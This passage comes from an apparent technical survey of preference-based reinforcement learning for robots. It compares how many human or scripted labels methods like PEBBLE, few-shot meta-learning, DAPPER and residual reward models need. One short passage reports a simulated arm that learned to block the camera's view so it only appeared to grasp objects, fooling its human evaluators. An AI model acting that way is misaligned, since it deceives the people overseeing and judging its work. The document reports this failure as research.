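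People may also shape rewards without being told to. Another reviewer of Christiano and colleagues suspected that people judge something like value, meaning how promising a situation is, and not just the reward in the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) developed a version of this idea in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. They assume that people judge a clip by its regret, which is the total amount by which its actions fall short of the best ones available. In one of their examples, every step has a reward of −1 until the task ends, so two clips of two steps each have the same sum, −2. In one clip every move is optimal, so the regret is 0. In the other, the moves lead away from the goal, and the regret is 4 because two steps are wasted and two more are needed to undo them. A teacher that adds up rewards would rate the clips equally, but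 most people would prefer the first.

If people do judge by regret, the network learns what Knox and colleagues call the optimal advantage. This function is 0 for the best action in every state and negative for all others. As a reward, its shaping is about as helpful as possible, because the policy can find the best action from the immediate reward alone. It also leaves the best policies unchanged, because it is equivalent to the safe kind of shaping with the best achievable return as the potential. A network trained on finitely many labels only approximates this function, and its errors can change which policy is best. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), regret described people's choices better than summed reward did. This could help explain why human labels sometimes do well, but not the results with 1,400 scripted labels, because the scripted teacher adds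 up rewards by design.

### An hour of attention and 70 hours of practice

At the contractors' pace, 700 labels take 35 minutes to an hour. The 700 pairs of 1.5-second clips add up to 35 minutes of footage. The policy practised for far longer than that, and the labels did not shorten its training.

The clearest figures come from teaching Hopper to do backflips, a task with no standard reward. The researchers gave about 900 labels in less than an hour, and the robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat. OpenAI's post announcing the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), puts the policy's total experience at about 70 hours of simulated time. The 900 pairs of clips would last 45 minutes, about 1% of the time a person would have needed to watch and score all that experience at normal speed. The simulator ran much faster than real time, but a physical robot would need almost three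 days without a break to gather the same experience. In *PEBBLE* (2021), Lee, Smith and Abbeel taught Hopper a backflip with 50 labels, using a method that reuses old experience.

The alternative to labelling was to write a formula. OpenAI's researchers spent two hours on this one:

$$R = \omega\,(1 + 0.3\,h + 0.1\,p + 0.05\,v)$$

Here ω is the speed at which the body rotates backwards, *h* its height, *v* its backward speed, and *p* the sum of each joint's control signal times its speed. The formula produced backflips, but the researchers found them much less elegant than those learned from labels. Labelling also took less than half as much human time. This comparison covers only one task, though, and the people who judged the backflips had developed the method. The researchers also used 800 labels to teach Cheetah to move forwards on one leg, again in under an hour.

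Human labels save nothing on tasks that already have a reward formula, such as the eight benchmarks, because a policy trained on the formula needs the same kind of practice and no human time.

### Which parts mattered

Christiano and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time and tested each variant with 700 scripted labels and five runs per task. One variant, which collected all its labels at the start of training, performed poorly because the early clips showed only part of what the reward depends on, and the policy then optimized only that part. In the team's Atari experiments, policies trained this way on Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same rally indefinitely.

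Another variant compared single frames instead of clips. Performance fell considerably, and the researchers estimated that they would have needed significantly more comparisons to make up for it. A second and a half of movement often shows whether the Walker robot is about to fall, but a single frame of it in mid-stride doesn't.

In a third variant, the program supplied the exact total reward of each clip, and the network learned to predict it. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, even though an exact total contains more information. The researchers attribute this to the widely varying scale of the rewards. Suppose three clips earn 1, 2 and 100. Predicting 90 for the third adds 100 to the squared error, while swapping the first two adds only 2, so training concentrates on the large numbers. Early in training, however, the policy may need the difference between 1 and 2 to improve.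 Comparisons avoid this problem of scale because they use only the order of the rewards. On Atari games, where the team reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither approach was consistently better.

Choosing questions by disagreement was less clearly useful, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing them at random. The researchers called their measure of disagreement a crude approximation and suggested choosing questions by how much the answers were expected to improve the policy.

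### How far the result carries

The results for human labels are the least reliable because each task had only one run. That is too few to separate the effect of human judgement from chance, especially as training on a learned reward varied more than usual. On Hopper, one contractor also departed from the labelling schedule, which made progress irregular. The estimate that human labels were between half as efficient as scripted labels and equally efficient is therefore rough. On Reacher and Cheetah, it also depends on a labeller who knew how the algorithm worked.

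The researchers also removed the standard tasks' penalty on large torques, the turning forces at the joints, because people cannot see torque in a video. This made the comparison with the environment reward fair, but the penalty matters on real hardware, where large torques use energy and wear out motors.

The second change made the experiment stricter. Christiano and colleagues gave all attempts the same length and replaced early endings with a penalty, which the reward model had to learn from the labels. In the standard versions of some tasks, an attempt ends when the robot falls, so any reward that is always positive favours staying upright. According to the documentation of imitation, a software library for reward learning, learning the sign of the reward is enough to solve CartPole, a standard pole-balancing task.

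The rewards were also easy to learn. All eight were linear or quadratic functions of the numbers the network received, such as positions and velocities, and the researchers noted that a simpler method would have been enough for these tasks alone. In theory, the number of labels needed depends mainly on how complicated the reward is, so 700 may be close to a best case. On Atari games, where the network received images, the team used 5,500 human labels per game and the results were more mixed. Policies trained on scripted labels came close to the reward-trained policy on Pong with 3,300 labels, but never matched it on Breakout or Space Invaders.

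A policy trained on people's judgements can also learn behaviour that only looks correct to them. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene that made depth easier to judge.

Later versions of the method have not always come so close to the results of training on the environment reward. When the PEBBLE team rebuilt it with PPO and used 1,400 scripted labels, it did not match PPO trained on the true reward in three walking and running tasks. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) used a similar version to teach a small drone to fly continuous vertical loops. With 1,000 scripted labels, it reached 55% of the score of a policy trained on a hand-written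 reward. This rose to 88% when they added estimates of the reward model's uncertainty, a bonus for exploring uncertain states, and regular resets of the worst network in the ensemble. These figures are averages of three runs that varied widely.

Merk and colleagues also trained a policy on 1,000 labels from one person. Labelling and training together took 4 hours and 43 minutes. At the pace of the 2017 contractors, the person's 1,064 comparisons would account for only 53 to 89 minutes of that. The policy flew the loops on a real drone. The labeller had written the reward formula for the same manoeuvre but agreed with it on only 61% of pairs, excluding ties. For a task like this, a policy that matched the formula's score might not be the one the formula's designer preferred.

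## PEBBLE: reusing past experience to save labels

The 2017 method needed few labels but a lot of practice, partly because its learning algorithm discarded old experience. When a new label corrected the reward model, the policy could learn from the correction only through new movements. Suppose the reward model has been overrating forward leans and label 400 corrects this. The simulator may already have produced thousands of forward leans, but because they were discarded, the robot has to lean forward again before the policy can learn that leaning now earns less reward.

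A policy that improves slowly also uses up labels, because people end up comparing many clips of much the same poor movement. PEBBLE, which Lee and colleagues published in 2021, uses SAC instead, so the policy can keep learning from everything the robot has done. It also makes the robot explore before anyone answers a question.

### How PEBBLE works

In the first phase there are no labels and the policy seeks out unfamiliar states. For each state *s*, the program finds the *k*-th most similar state in its records, $s_k$, and pays a novelty bonus of

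$$r = \ln \lVert s - s_k \rVert$$

If that neighbour is 0.1 away, the bonus is −2.3, and if it is 1 away, the bonus is 0, so states in crowded regions get lower bonuses. The average of these logarithms estimates, up to a constant, the entropy of the visited states, which measures how widely they are spread. The robot ends this phase with recordings of varied movement. A person might then start by comparing a clip of the robot rolling over with one of it half standing up, which gives more information about the goal than comparing two clips of random twitching.

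The second phase is reward learning, and it closely follows the 2017 method, including the ensemble of three networks.

PEBBLE also relabels past experience, recomputing every reward in SAC's buffer whenever the reward model changes. Suppose the Walker robot tips forward early in training and the reward model scores the step at 0.8, but after 100 more labels it would score that step at −0.3. If the buffer kept the old score, the critic would go on learning that tipping forward is good. Worse, two identical movements could have different rewards only because they happened at different times. With relabelling, a label that arrives after 500,000 steps can change what the policy learns from all 500,000, and this takes only some extra computation.

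SAC then updates the critic and the policy on the relabelled experience while the robot continues to gather more. At regular intervals, PEBBLE collects more labels, retrains the reward model and relabels the buffer again.

### Matching SAC with 1,400 labels

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE on three simulated tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite: walking on two legs (Walker), running (Cheetah) and walking on four legs (Quadruped). A scripted teacher answered the comparisons without mistakes. With 1,400 labels, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward. With up to 2,100 labels, the team's PPO version of the 2017 method still fell short of PPO trained on the true reward.

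Each method was compared with its own algorithm trained on the true reward, so the result does not simply reflect SAC being a better algorithm than PPO. At 3 to 5 seconds each, 1,400 labels would take a person between 70 minutes and two hours. That is twice as many labels as the 700 used in 2017, but the tasks and their rewards were different, so the two counts are little help in judging which method needs fewer.

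PEBBLE performs worse with fewer labels. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2023) reran it on the same three tasks. The paper reports the ratio of PEBBLE's return to SAC's, averaged over all of training, so a policy that catches up late still scores below 1. With 500 scripted labels, the ratio was 0.74 on Walker, 0.56 on Quadruped and 0.86 on Cheetah. With 50, it was between 0.21 and 0.38.

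### Tens of thousands of labels for a robot arm

Robot arms needed far more. Lee and colleagues used six Meta-World tasks, again with a scripted teacher, and gave the method these budgets:

| Tasks | Labels | Answering time at 3 to 5 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| Door Open, Window Open, Drawer Close, Button Press | 2,500 to 10,000 | 2 to 14 hours |
| Sweep Into, Drawer Open | 25,000 to 50,000 | 21 to 69 hours |

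Even the lower figure for Drawer Open, 25,000 labels, would take a person 21 to 35 hours to provide. Christiano and colleagues put 5,000 labels at roughly 5 hours of work, and at that pace 25,000 would take 25 hours. A person working eight-hour days would need most of a week to convey the one-line drawer formula given earlier. In the experiment, a program gave the answers almost instantly. The results show that comparisons can teach these tasks, but not that it would be practical for a person to teach them this way.

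It isn't obvious why the arm tasks need so many labels. Metcalf and colleagues note that observations in Meta-World are very similar to one another. The drawer stays still unless the gripper reaches it, so many clips probably differ only in how the arm moves through empty space. The novelty bonus may not help much, because an arm can reach many new positions without touching anything.

Later work has used smaller budgets. In *UBP2*, Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave their method and its competitors 5,000 labels each for Sweep Into and Drawer Open, and 500 for the easiest tasks. *Few-Shot Preference Learning* cut PEBBLE's budgets about twentyfold by using data from earlier tasks. But smaller budgets save labels only if performance holds up. When Metcalf and colleagues gave PEBBLE 10,000 labels on Sweep Into, its ratio to SAC was 0.28.

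### Which parts mattered

Lee and colleagues tested how much each part of PEBBLE contributed on Quadruped. Adding relabelling to SAC with a learned reward made a large difference. Adding exploration before the first labels then improved both learning speed and final performance. The two parts complement each other because exploration makes the early labels more informative and relabelling applies the later ones to old experience.

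PEBBLE also compared three ways of choosing questions: picking pairs at random, picking pairs on which the three networks disagreed, and picking pairs whose predicted answer was closest to 50:50 (the highest entropy). Both selective methods beat random choice on Quadruped, but neither did on Walker or Cheetah. This fits the mixed results from 2017. Choosing questions well seems to matter more on harder tasks, though the evidence here is only three tasks.

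A buffer also makes it harder to choose questions, because many of its clips show movements the current policy would no longer make. Labels on such clips may do little to help the policy learn what it needs next. One remedy is to favour clips that resemble the policy's present behaviour, but Heo et al. (2026) warn in *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset* that doing only this makes the guidance too local. The reward model then tends to overfit to early feedback and overestimate. Their method therefore resets the reward model and its critic from time to time.

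The last test varied segment length. Labels for longer segments were more useful for training Quadruped than labels for single steps, as they were for Walker in 2017. Lee and colleagues think longer segments give the reward model more context.

### A Walker on one leg

In a few further experiments, people supplied the labels, and the budgets were much smaller. Besides the Hopper backflip, these included making a pole on a cart spin like a windmill, which took 50 queries, and teaching Quadruped to wave a front leg, which took 200. These behaviours have no benchmark reward, so the evidence of success is that the videos look right.

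The most interesting case is one that does have a benchmark reward. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) gives the reward for Walker in this form:

$$R = \frac{3 \cdot \text{standing} + \text{upright}}{4} \cdot \text{move}$$

Here *standing* depends on the height of the torso, *upright* on its angle and *move* on forward speed. The formula has no term for the legs. Lee and colleagues found that a policy trained on the benchmark reward hopped on one leg and still got the maximum score. After 200 labels from a person, Walker walked on both legs.

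The scripted teacher could not have taught this. If one clip shows hopping and another shows walking with the same height, posture and speed, their total rewards are equal and the teacher labels them a tie. More scripted labels would not help, because the reward used to produce them doesn't distinguish hopping from walking. A policy that matches SAC on this task has learned to earn a high reward, which it can do by hopping.

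The 1,400 labels therefore measure only how many comparisons it takes to teach a particular formula. That is useful for comparing algorithms, but a person who wants a robot to walk may need more or fewer. The person who gave 200 labels was teaching a different goal and could judge the result by eye, whereas the scripted runs had to match a score, so the two counts don't show that people need a seventh as many labels. A two-legged walk could score slightly lower on the benchmark and still be what people wanted.

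An engineer could presumably fix the formula by adding a term for using both legs. But someone would first have to watch the robot and notice the hopping, and that person could also give 200 labels in 10 to 17 minutes. The benchmark reward is a better measure for tasks with a clear result. If a drawer is open, most people will agree that the robot succeeded, although they may still care how hard it pulled.

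The evaluation measure has hardly changed since. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026), a study of unreliable labellers, builds its method on PEBBLE. On Walker, it uses 500 to 5,000 comparisons and measures performance by the true return. *Residual Reward Models* also builds on PEBBLE and uses the same measure for its walking tasks.

### Learning how the robot moves

Each step stored in PEBBLE's buffer also records what happened after an action. Metcalf and colleagues use this information to train the reward model. Their network first learns to predict an internal summary of the next state from the current state and action, which requires no labels. A final layer then turns what the network has learned into a reward. The idea is that actions with similar outcomes should get similar rewards, so each label should generalise further.

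They tried two ways of training the predictions. This table shows the one that worked on both kinds of task, with the same ratio to SAC as before, averaged over ten runs:

| Task | Scripted labels | PEBBLE | With learned predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 50 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| Walker | 500 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Quadruped | 50 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Quadruped | 500 | 0.56 | 1.10 |
| Cheetah | 50 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
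| Cheetah | 500 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Button Press | 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Button Press | 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Sweep Into | 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.47 |

Metcalf and colleagues conclude that their method keeps PEBBLE's performance with a tenth of the labels. This is roughly true for the walking and running tasks if we pick the better of the method's two versions for each task. The version not shown in the table reached 0.65 on Quadruped with 50 labels, but it failed completely on the arm tasks, where it learned to give every state the same summary. Even with a quarter of the labels, the version in the table did worse on the arm tasks than ordinary PEBBLE did with the full budget.

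A learned model of movement can also save environment steps, which are harder to collect than labels on a real robot. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2023) trains a network to predict the next state and uses it to plan the robot's actions. Before each move, the planner samples many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and scores the results with the reward model. It then repeats the process with new sequences close to the best ones. The robot carries out only the first action of the final plan, then plans again.

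The program can ask a person to compare attempts that the planner discarded. Early planning rounds produce nearly random movements and later rounds produce good ones, so the person can compare varied clips without the robot having to move. But the clips show predicted movements, so if the predictions are wrong, the person judges movements the robot would not make. Liu and colleagues tested this only with a scripted teacher, which made no mistakes and skipped pairs that were too close.

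The MoP-RL paper compares its own method with PEBBLE at equal numbers of labels. Each sum in the table is the attempts made before any labels plus the attempts made while learning the task. PEBBLE used the earlier attempts to explore, and MoP-RL used them to learn its predictions.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE attempts | PEBBLE result | MoP-RL attempts | MoP-RL result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, from coordinates | 60 | 150 + 200 = 350 | 100% success | 1,000 + 30 = 1,030 | 100% success |
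| Maze, from images | 1,000 | 5,000 + 3,300 = 8,300 | 0% success | 2,000 + 800 = 2,800 | 25% success |
| Scratching an itch with an arm | 80 | 150 + 100 = 250 | reward −46.1 | 2,500 + 8 = 2,508 | reward −26.9 |

MoP-RL needed far fewer attempts than PEBBLE once labeling started, but more in total on two of the three tasks. The third was the maze with images, which PEBBLE was not designed for and never solved.

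MoP-RL's initial attempts are easier to justify if several people each want the robot to do something different, because its predictions don't depend on anyone's preferences. In the first maze, each new person would add 30 attempts with MoP-RL and 200 with PEBBLE, assuming that PEBBLE can also reuse its exploration. Both methods would need 1,150 attempts for five people, and MoP-RL would need fewer for six or more.

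Demonstrations also helped. Liu and colleagues trained a policy to copy a few imperfect demonstrations, added varying amounts of random noise to its actions inside the learned model, and assumed that noisier attempts were worse. This gave them synthetic preference pairs without using more robot time or asking people more questions. With ten demonstrations, success in the image maze rose from 25% to 69%.

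UBP2 removes the separate data collection by learning the predictions, the reward and the policy together. While labels remain, its planner also favours movements whose outcome or reward is uncertain. Nabail and colleagues compared it with two extensions of PEBBLE on ten Meta-World tasks, using scripted labels and a million environment steps. Averaged over training, UBP2 succeeded 76% of the time, against 61% and 62% for the extensions. On Drawer Open, it succeeded 78% of the time, against 36% and 38%, but on Sweep Into its success rate was only 36%, about the same as that of the better extension.

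Planning replaces some of the robot's real experience with computation. With the settings in the paper, UBP2 predicts more than 21,000 steps before taking each real one while it is still collecting labels. Prediction alone helped only a little. A version of UBP2 that planned with learned dynamics but did not seek out uncertainty, either in its movements or in its choice of questions, averaged 63%, barely ahead of the methods with no dynamics model.

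## Few-shot preference learning: using prior tasks to save labels

PEBBLE trains a new reward model from scratch for every task. Someone labeling clips of a drawer task must first teach it that the gripper should approach the handle, even if the robot can already open windows and doors. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) train the reward model on earlier tasks first, so people only need to teach it how the new task differs from the old ones.

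### A reward model that adapts quickly

The first stage takes a set of comparisons $D_i$ from each of *N* earlier tasks and repeatedly updates the reward model's weights ψ:

$$\psi \leftarrow \psi - \beta\,\nabla_\psi \sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(\psi - \alpha \nabla_\psi L(\psi, D_i),\; D_i\big)$$

Here *L* is the cross-entropy loss on a set of comparisons, and α and β are the step sizes. The expression $\psi - \alpha \nabla_\psi L(\psi, D_i)$ gives the weights after one gradient step on task *i*'s comparisons. The update lowers the loss that remains after this step, summed over all the earlier tasks. This algorithm is called model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML).

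If one earlier task rewards opening a drawer and another rewards closing it, no single set of weights fits both. MAML looks for weights that a few labels can turn into a good reward model for either task. A model with such weights might already reward moving the gripper to the handle, and need the labels only to learn whether to reward opening or closing the drawer.

In the second stage, the robot practises the new task with SAC while people or a program compare clips at regular intervals, much as in PEBBLE. After each round of comparisons, the algorithm resets the reward model to ψ and fine-tunes it on all the new task's labels so far, in at most 40 steps. If the model still gets more than 5% of those labels wrong, the algorithm switches to ordinary training.

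A variant that started from ψ but kept training the same network, without resets, generally did better than PEBBLE but worse than the full method.

### A twentyfold cut on Meta-World

Hejna and Sadigh trained the reward model on ten Meta-World tasks and tested it on six others with scripted labels. They gave each new task a twentieth of the largest budget in PEBBLE's experiments:

| New task | Scripted labels | Answering time at 3 to 5 seconds each |
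|---|---|---|
| Window Close, Door Close | 200 | 10 to 17 minutes |
| Door Unlock, Button Press | 500 | 25 to 42 minutes |
| Drawer Open | 1,000 | 50 to 83 minutes |
| Sweep Into | 2,500 | 2 to 3.5 hours |

The policies matched SAC trained on the true reward on every task except Button Press. PEBBLE learned nothing useful from the same number of labels. On Window Close, Door Unlock and Sweep Into, half the number of labels listed in the table gave nearly the same results.

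The method also taught Cheetah to run at 1.5 metres per second with about 100 labels, while PEBBLE was still not close after 1,000 labels. This was an easy case for reusing earlier tasks, because the reward model had already trained on ten other target speeds, including 1.25 and 1.75.

For a test on a real arm, a Franka Panda, the policies trained in simulation on scripted labels, 200 for reaching and 2,000 for pushing a block. The table gives the average distance from the goal on the real robot:

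| Task | Few-shot method | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching, first goal | 6.1 cm | 10.5 cm |
| Reaching, second goal | 5.6 cm | 12.9 cm |
| Pushing, first goal | 18.8 cm | 28.0 cm |
| Pushing, second goal | 5.6 cm | 17.3 cm |

The few-shot method was more accurate throughout. Hejna and Sadigh defined success as ending within 2.5 cm of the goal for reaching and 5 cm for pushing, but all eight average distances, across both methods, were above these limits.

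### Where the label cost went

The ten earlier tasks also needed labels. Hejna and Sadigh used 25 variations of each task, with objects and goals in different places, and 6,000 comparisons per variation, or 1.5 million in total. A program labelled the comparisons using Meta-World's reward functions. Most of the clips came from scripted policies that could already do the tasks.

At 3 to 5 seconds each, 1.5 million answers would take a person 1,250 to 2,080 hours, or between seven months and a year of full-time work. The six new tasks together needed about 93,000 fewer labels than they would have with a label budget twenty times as large. If people had to label the earlier tasks too, the reward model would have to be used for almost 100 new tasks before it saved any labels overall. That number would be lower if fewer comparisons on the earlier tasks were enough.

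The method therefore suits a laboratory that already has simulated tasks with working rewards. Hejna and Sadigh suggest that a laboratory without those rewards could use existing policies for the earlier tasks instead. A program could generate synthetic preference pairs by assuming, for example, that the drawer policy opens drawers better than the window policy does. Their experiments did not use this approach. They also expect a reward model trained from scratch to work better when the new task is very unlike the earlier ones.

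Two recent methods need no labels on the new task. *PrefO2O* (2026) learns what preferred trajectories have in common across earlier tasks, and uses this to reward and label behaviour on a new one. *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (2026) deals with preferences about how a robot does a task. It trains a recogniser on labelled earlier tasks and uses it to label demonstrations of the new task, with 96.4% accuracy in simulation. Policies trained on these labels followed the requested preference 24.4 percentage points more often than policies with ordinary fine-tuning. Someone still has to supply demonstrations that contain the preferred behaviour, and the recogniser can identify only the preferences on a predefined list.

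### Questions that people cannot answer

With so few labels needed, Hejna and Sadigh could try the method with people. One user, an expert in this kind of learning, trained four policies at once on each of four tasks, two with the few-shot method and two with PEBBLE. The last column divides the session by the number of questions and so includes time spent waiting:

| Task | Questions per policy | Session | Time per question |
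|---|---|---|---|
| Point Mass (move a dot to a goal) | 36 | 22 minutes | 9 seconds |
| Reacher | 48 | 28 minutes | 9 seconds |
| Window Close | 64 | 45 minutes | 11 seconds |
| Door Close | 100 | 1 hour | 9 seconds |

On Point Mass and Reacher, the few-shot policies ended closer to the goal than PEBBLE's. PEBBLE failed completely on Window Close but made some progress on Door Close, probably because a robot can close a door by slamming its arm into it. The pretrained reward model favoured taking hold of the handle first, which the task did not require. Hejna and Sadigh give this as an example of earlier tasks constraining a reward too much.

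In these trials, the two clips in a pair often looked identical to the person comparing them, a problem that scripted labels had hidden. The program chose the pairs on which its reward models disagreed most. Because the models receive exact positions, they can disagree about a small shift in the arm's joints that nobody would notice in a video. A scripted teacher can still label such a pair because it only compares two sums.

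Hejna and Sadigh made three changes: they let the user skip questions, chose the first half of the Meta-World questions at random because random pairs are less likely to be nearly identical, and trained the policy for longer between rounds. The user then skipped few questions and mostly agreed with the true reward. Since the changes were made together, it is unclear from the trials how much each one helped. Giving up selection by disagreement was not a great loss, though. In the scripted experiments, it clearly beat random choice on Drawer Open but made no difference on some other tasks.

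The pretrained reward model also made questions easier to answer because it led the robot to touch objects early. Near the end of one session, the user was choosing between a closed window and an open one, while with PEBBLE the choice was between two similar arm positions.

Four users, all familiar with robot learning, each gave 48 answers per policy on Reacher. The few-shot method beat PEBBLE for all four, but its results got worse when a user's answers agreed with the true reward less than 75% of the time.

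### Learning which pairs people can tell apart

In *DAPPER*, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) train the robot to behave in ways that people can tell apart. To measure how often people can't decide, they first had five participants watch a reference video of ANYmal, a four-legged robot, and judge which of two other clips was closer to it in body height and tilt. For the most similar pairs, participants answered "can't decide" about 60% of the time. When they chose, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of difficulty. An answer took about 7 seconds.

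Kadokawa and colleagues express the difference between two clips as a single number. All participants could always decide between the clips when this number was above 0.4. If the tilt is equal, a difference of 0.3 means that the robot's body is about 17 cm closer to the right height in one clip than in the other.

Each round of DAPPER has these steps:

1. A new policy trains from scratch, because one that continued from the last would move much as before.
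2. The program pairs clips of the new policy with clips of older ones, and a person answers ten questions. "Can't decide" is a valid answer.
3. The decided pairs train the reward model. All the answers train a second network, the discriminator, which estimates the probability that a person could decide about a given pair.
4. The next policy trains on a mixture of the two, with a weight of 0.4 on the learned reward and 0.6 on how easily people should be able to tell it from earlier policies.

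The discriminator's estimates can also influence which older policy appears in a question, but with the setting the team found best, they change the odds between two older policies by at most 0.1%, so the choice is practically random. Stronger selection made more of the questions answerable, but the questions were less varied and learning needed more of them.

In the main experiments, a program replaced the participants. It compared each clip with a target and answered "can't decide" when the difference was below 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4. Kadokawa and colleagues report that DAPPER needed about a tenth as many questions as earlier methods, including PEBBLE. At the strictest threshold, the earlier methods did not reach the target within 2,000 questions. DAPPER without the reward for being distinguishable needed more than three times as many questions as the full version at that threshold.

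DAPPER also beat the basic method when the program could decide every pair, presumably because policies trained from scratch vary more, so difficult questions don't explain all of the saving in labels. Easier pairs also helped an unreliable labeller. Of the pairs that the AI model GPT-5 decided, it labelled 85% correctly with DAPPER and 62% with the basic method.

DAPPER saves labels by using a lot of simulation. Each new policy trains for 4.9 million time steps, or about 27 hours of walking at the robot's 50 time steps a second, and then people answer ten questions. On one graphics card, a round takes 13 to 14 minutes, including just over a minute of answering. DAPPER still needs hundreds of questions, and answering 200 would take 23 minutes, spread over about four and a half hours. Even so, the process took about half as long as the fastest version of the basic method, which needed many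 more rounds.

The goal was also simple, because fixed constraints handled walking speed, direction and collisions. The reward model only had to learn preferences over two to six numbers, such as body height and the timing of the legs, and it received these numbers directly. The team transferred a crawling gait to a real ANYmal, but the program provided the labels used to learn it.

### Fifty labels in place of 500

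Metcalf and colleagues' dynamics-aware reward models also learn to predict the outcome of each action. With 50 labels, they only roughly matched PEBBLE's 500-label results when the robot's joint positions were available. Their advantage was clearer when the reward model and policy had to work from camera images. On Quadruped, the dynamics-aware version reached 0.53 of SAC's return with 50 labels, against 0.23 for PEBBLE with 500. On Walker, the figures were 0.28 and 0.11. Neither method learned to run from images, and even 0.53 falls well short of matching the environment reward.

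Metcalf and colleagues checked whether predicting movement was what helped by replacing it with another task that needs no labels, recognising altered copies of the same image. With 500 labels on Walker, this version reached 0.24, compared with 0.57 for the version that predicted movement.

On the arm tasks, the gain seems to have a different source. The method requires a redesigned network that processes the state and the action separately before combining them, and Metcalf and colleagues also tested this network without the predictions:

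| Task | Scripted labels | PEBBLE | Redesigned network only | With learned predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 500 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Quadruped | 500 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 1.10 |
| Button Press | 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Sweep Into | 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.21 |

They conclude that the redesign makes no meaningful difference. That fits the first two rows, but on the arm tasks the redesigned network did at least as well without predictions as with them. Results varied widely between runs, so the order of the last two columns may be due to chance.

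Later work applies similar ideas to offline learning. The method in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) learns about the environment before it uses any labels. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a pretrained video model to extend a few labels to similar unlabelled pairs.

### Correcting an imperfect reward

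Often an engineer can write a rough reward in a minute, such as the negative distance from the gripper to a button. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues keep such a reward fixed and use labels only to learn a correction:

$$R(s,a) = r_0(s,a) + r'\big(s,a,r_0(s,a)\big)$$

Here $r_0$ is the prior reward, and $r'$ is a network that outputs a number between −1 and 1. Training fits their sum to the labels with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. As the prior, the team tried hand-written distances, code that GPT-5 wrote from a description of the task, and a reward learned from 50 demonstrations.

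A more obvious approach is to learn a reward from demonstrations and then fine-tune the same network on labels. On Button Press, this stalled at 20% success, whereas adding a separate correction to the same learned reward reached 100%. The researchers think the abrupt change of training objective destabilises the network and degrades what it had learned, which a separate correction leaves intact.

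The prior does not have to be good. Policies trained on priors alone succeeded at most 60% of the time, but with the correction, success reached 100% even with a prior that rewarded only moving the hand to the object, or one with its sign reversed. Suppose the reversed prior gives 0.3 at 30 cm from the goal and 0.1 at 10 cm, so it rewards being further away. The correction network receives this value as an input and can learn to output −2 times it. The sums are then −0.3 at 30 cm and −0.1 at 10 cm, so the closer position gets the higher reward.

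If there are enough labels to correct a reversed prior, there are probably enough to teach the task without a prior. The standard budget in these experiments was 5,000 scripted labels, and a prior should matter more when labels are scarce or wrong. When the team cut the number of questions per round from 50 to 5, for a total of 500 labels, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60%. With a hand-written or GPT-5 prior, it stayed at 85% or above. When 10% of the labels on Button Press were wrong, an extension of PEBBLE succeeded 16% of the time without a prior and 99% of the time with a hand-written one. When 15% were wrong, it succeeded 2% of the time without the prior and 46% with it.

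Five volunteers also supplied the 400 human labels for Window Open mentioned earlier. With a prior that rewarded only moving the hand to the window, the policy learned faster than PEBBLE's and succeeded more often. However, the labelling screen showed each clip's total reward above it as a rough guide, so the volunteers' answers may have followed the reward formula more closely than unaided judgements would have.

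In tests on a real Franka arm, the prior helped policies trained in simulation much more on a harder task than on an easy one. After 800,000 simulated steps and 8,000 scripted labels, the success rate at pushing a block was 95% with the prior and 90% with PEBBLE, which had no prior. At picking up a block and carrying it to a goal, the success rate was 95% with the prior and 0% with PEBBLE.

### Adding a human reward to the environment reward

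Residual models still use labels to recover the reward for the task itself. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, assume that a good environment reward exists and use labels to convey how the robot should do the task. Their simulated vehicle drives across a two-dimensional map to a goal. The environment reward covers progress, collisions and smooth control, and the policy trains on

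$$R = r_{\text{env}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{human}}$$

where λ is a small weight, 0.1 or 0.2 in the main tests. The human reward comes from 350 comparisons between two paths through the same obstacles. For each one, the person also ticked reasons for the choice, such as safe clearance or a shorter path, and the network learned to predict both the choice and the reasons. It then stayed fixed while the policy trained.

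With λ at 0.2, the vehicle reached the goal without a collision 77.5% of the time, compared with 67.5% on the environment reward alone. The comparisons did not achieve this by themselves. Nayak and colleagues trained the human reward in four ways and had three annotators judge the resulting paths without knowing which policy had produced them:

| Human reward trained on | Success, λ = 0.1 | Success, λ = 0.2 | Chosen by annotators, λ = 0.1 | Chosen by annotators, λ = 0.2 |
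|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 66.7% | 65.0% | 33% | 23% |
| Comparisons and reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% | 65% | 67% |
| Comparisons and a smoothness penalty | 75.0% | 81.7% | 68% | 82% |
| All three | 78.3% | 73.3% | 67% | 80% |

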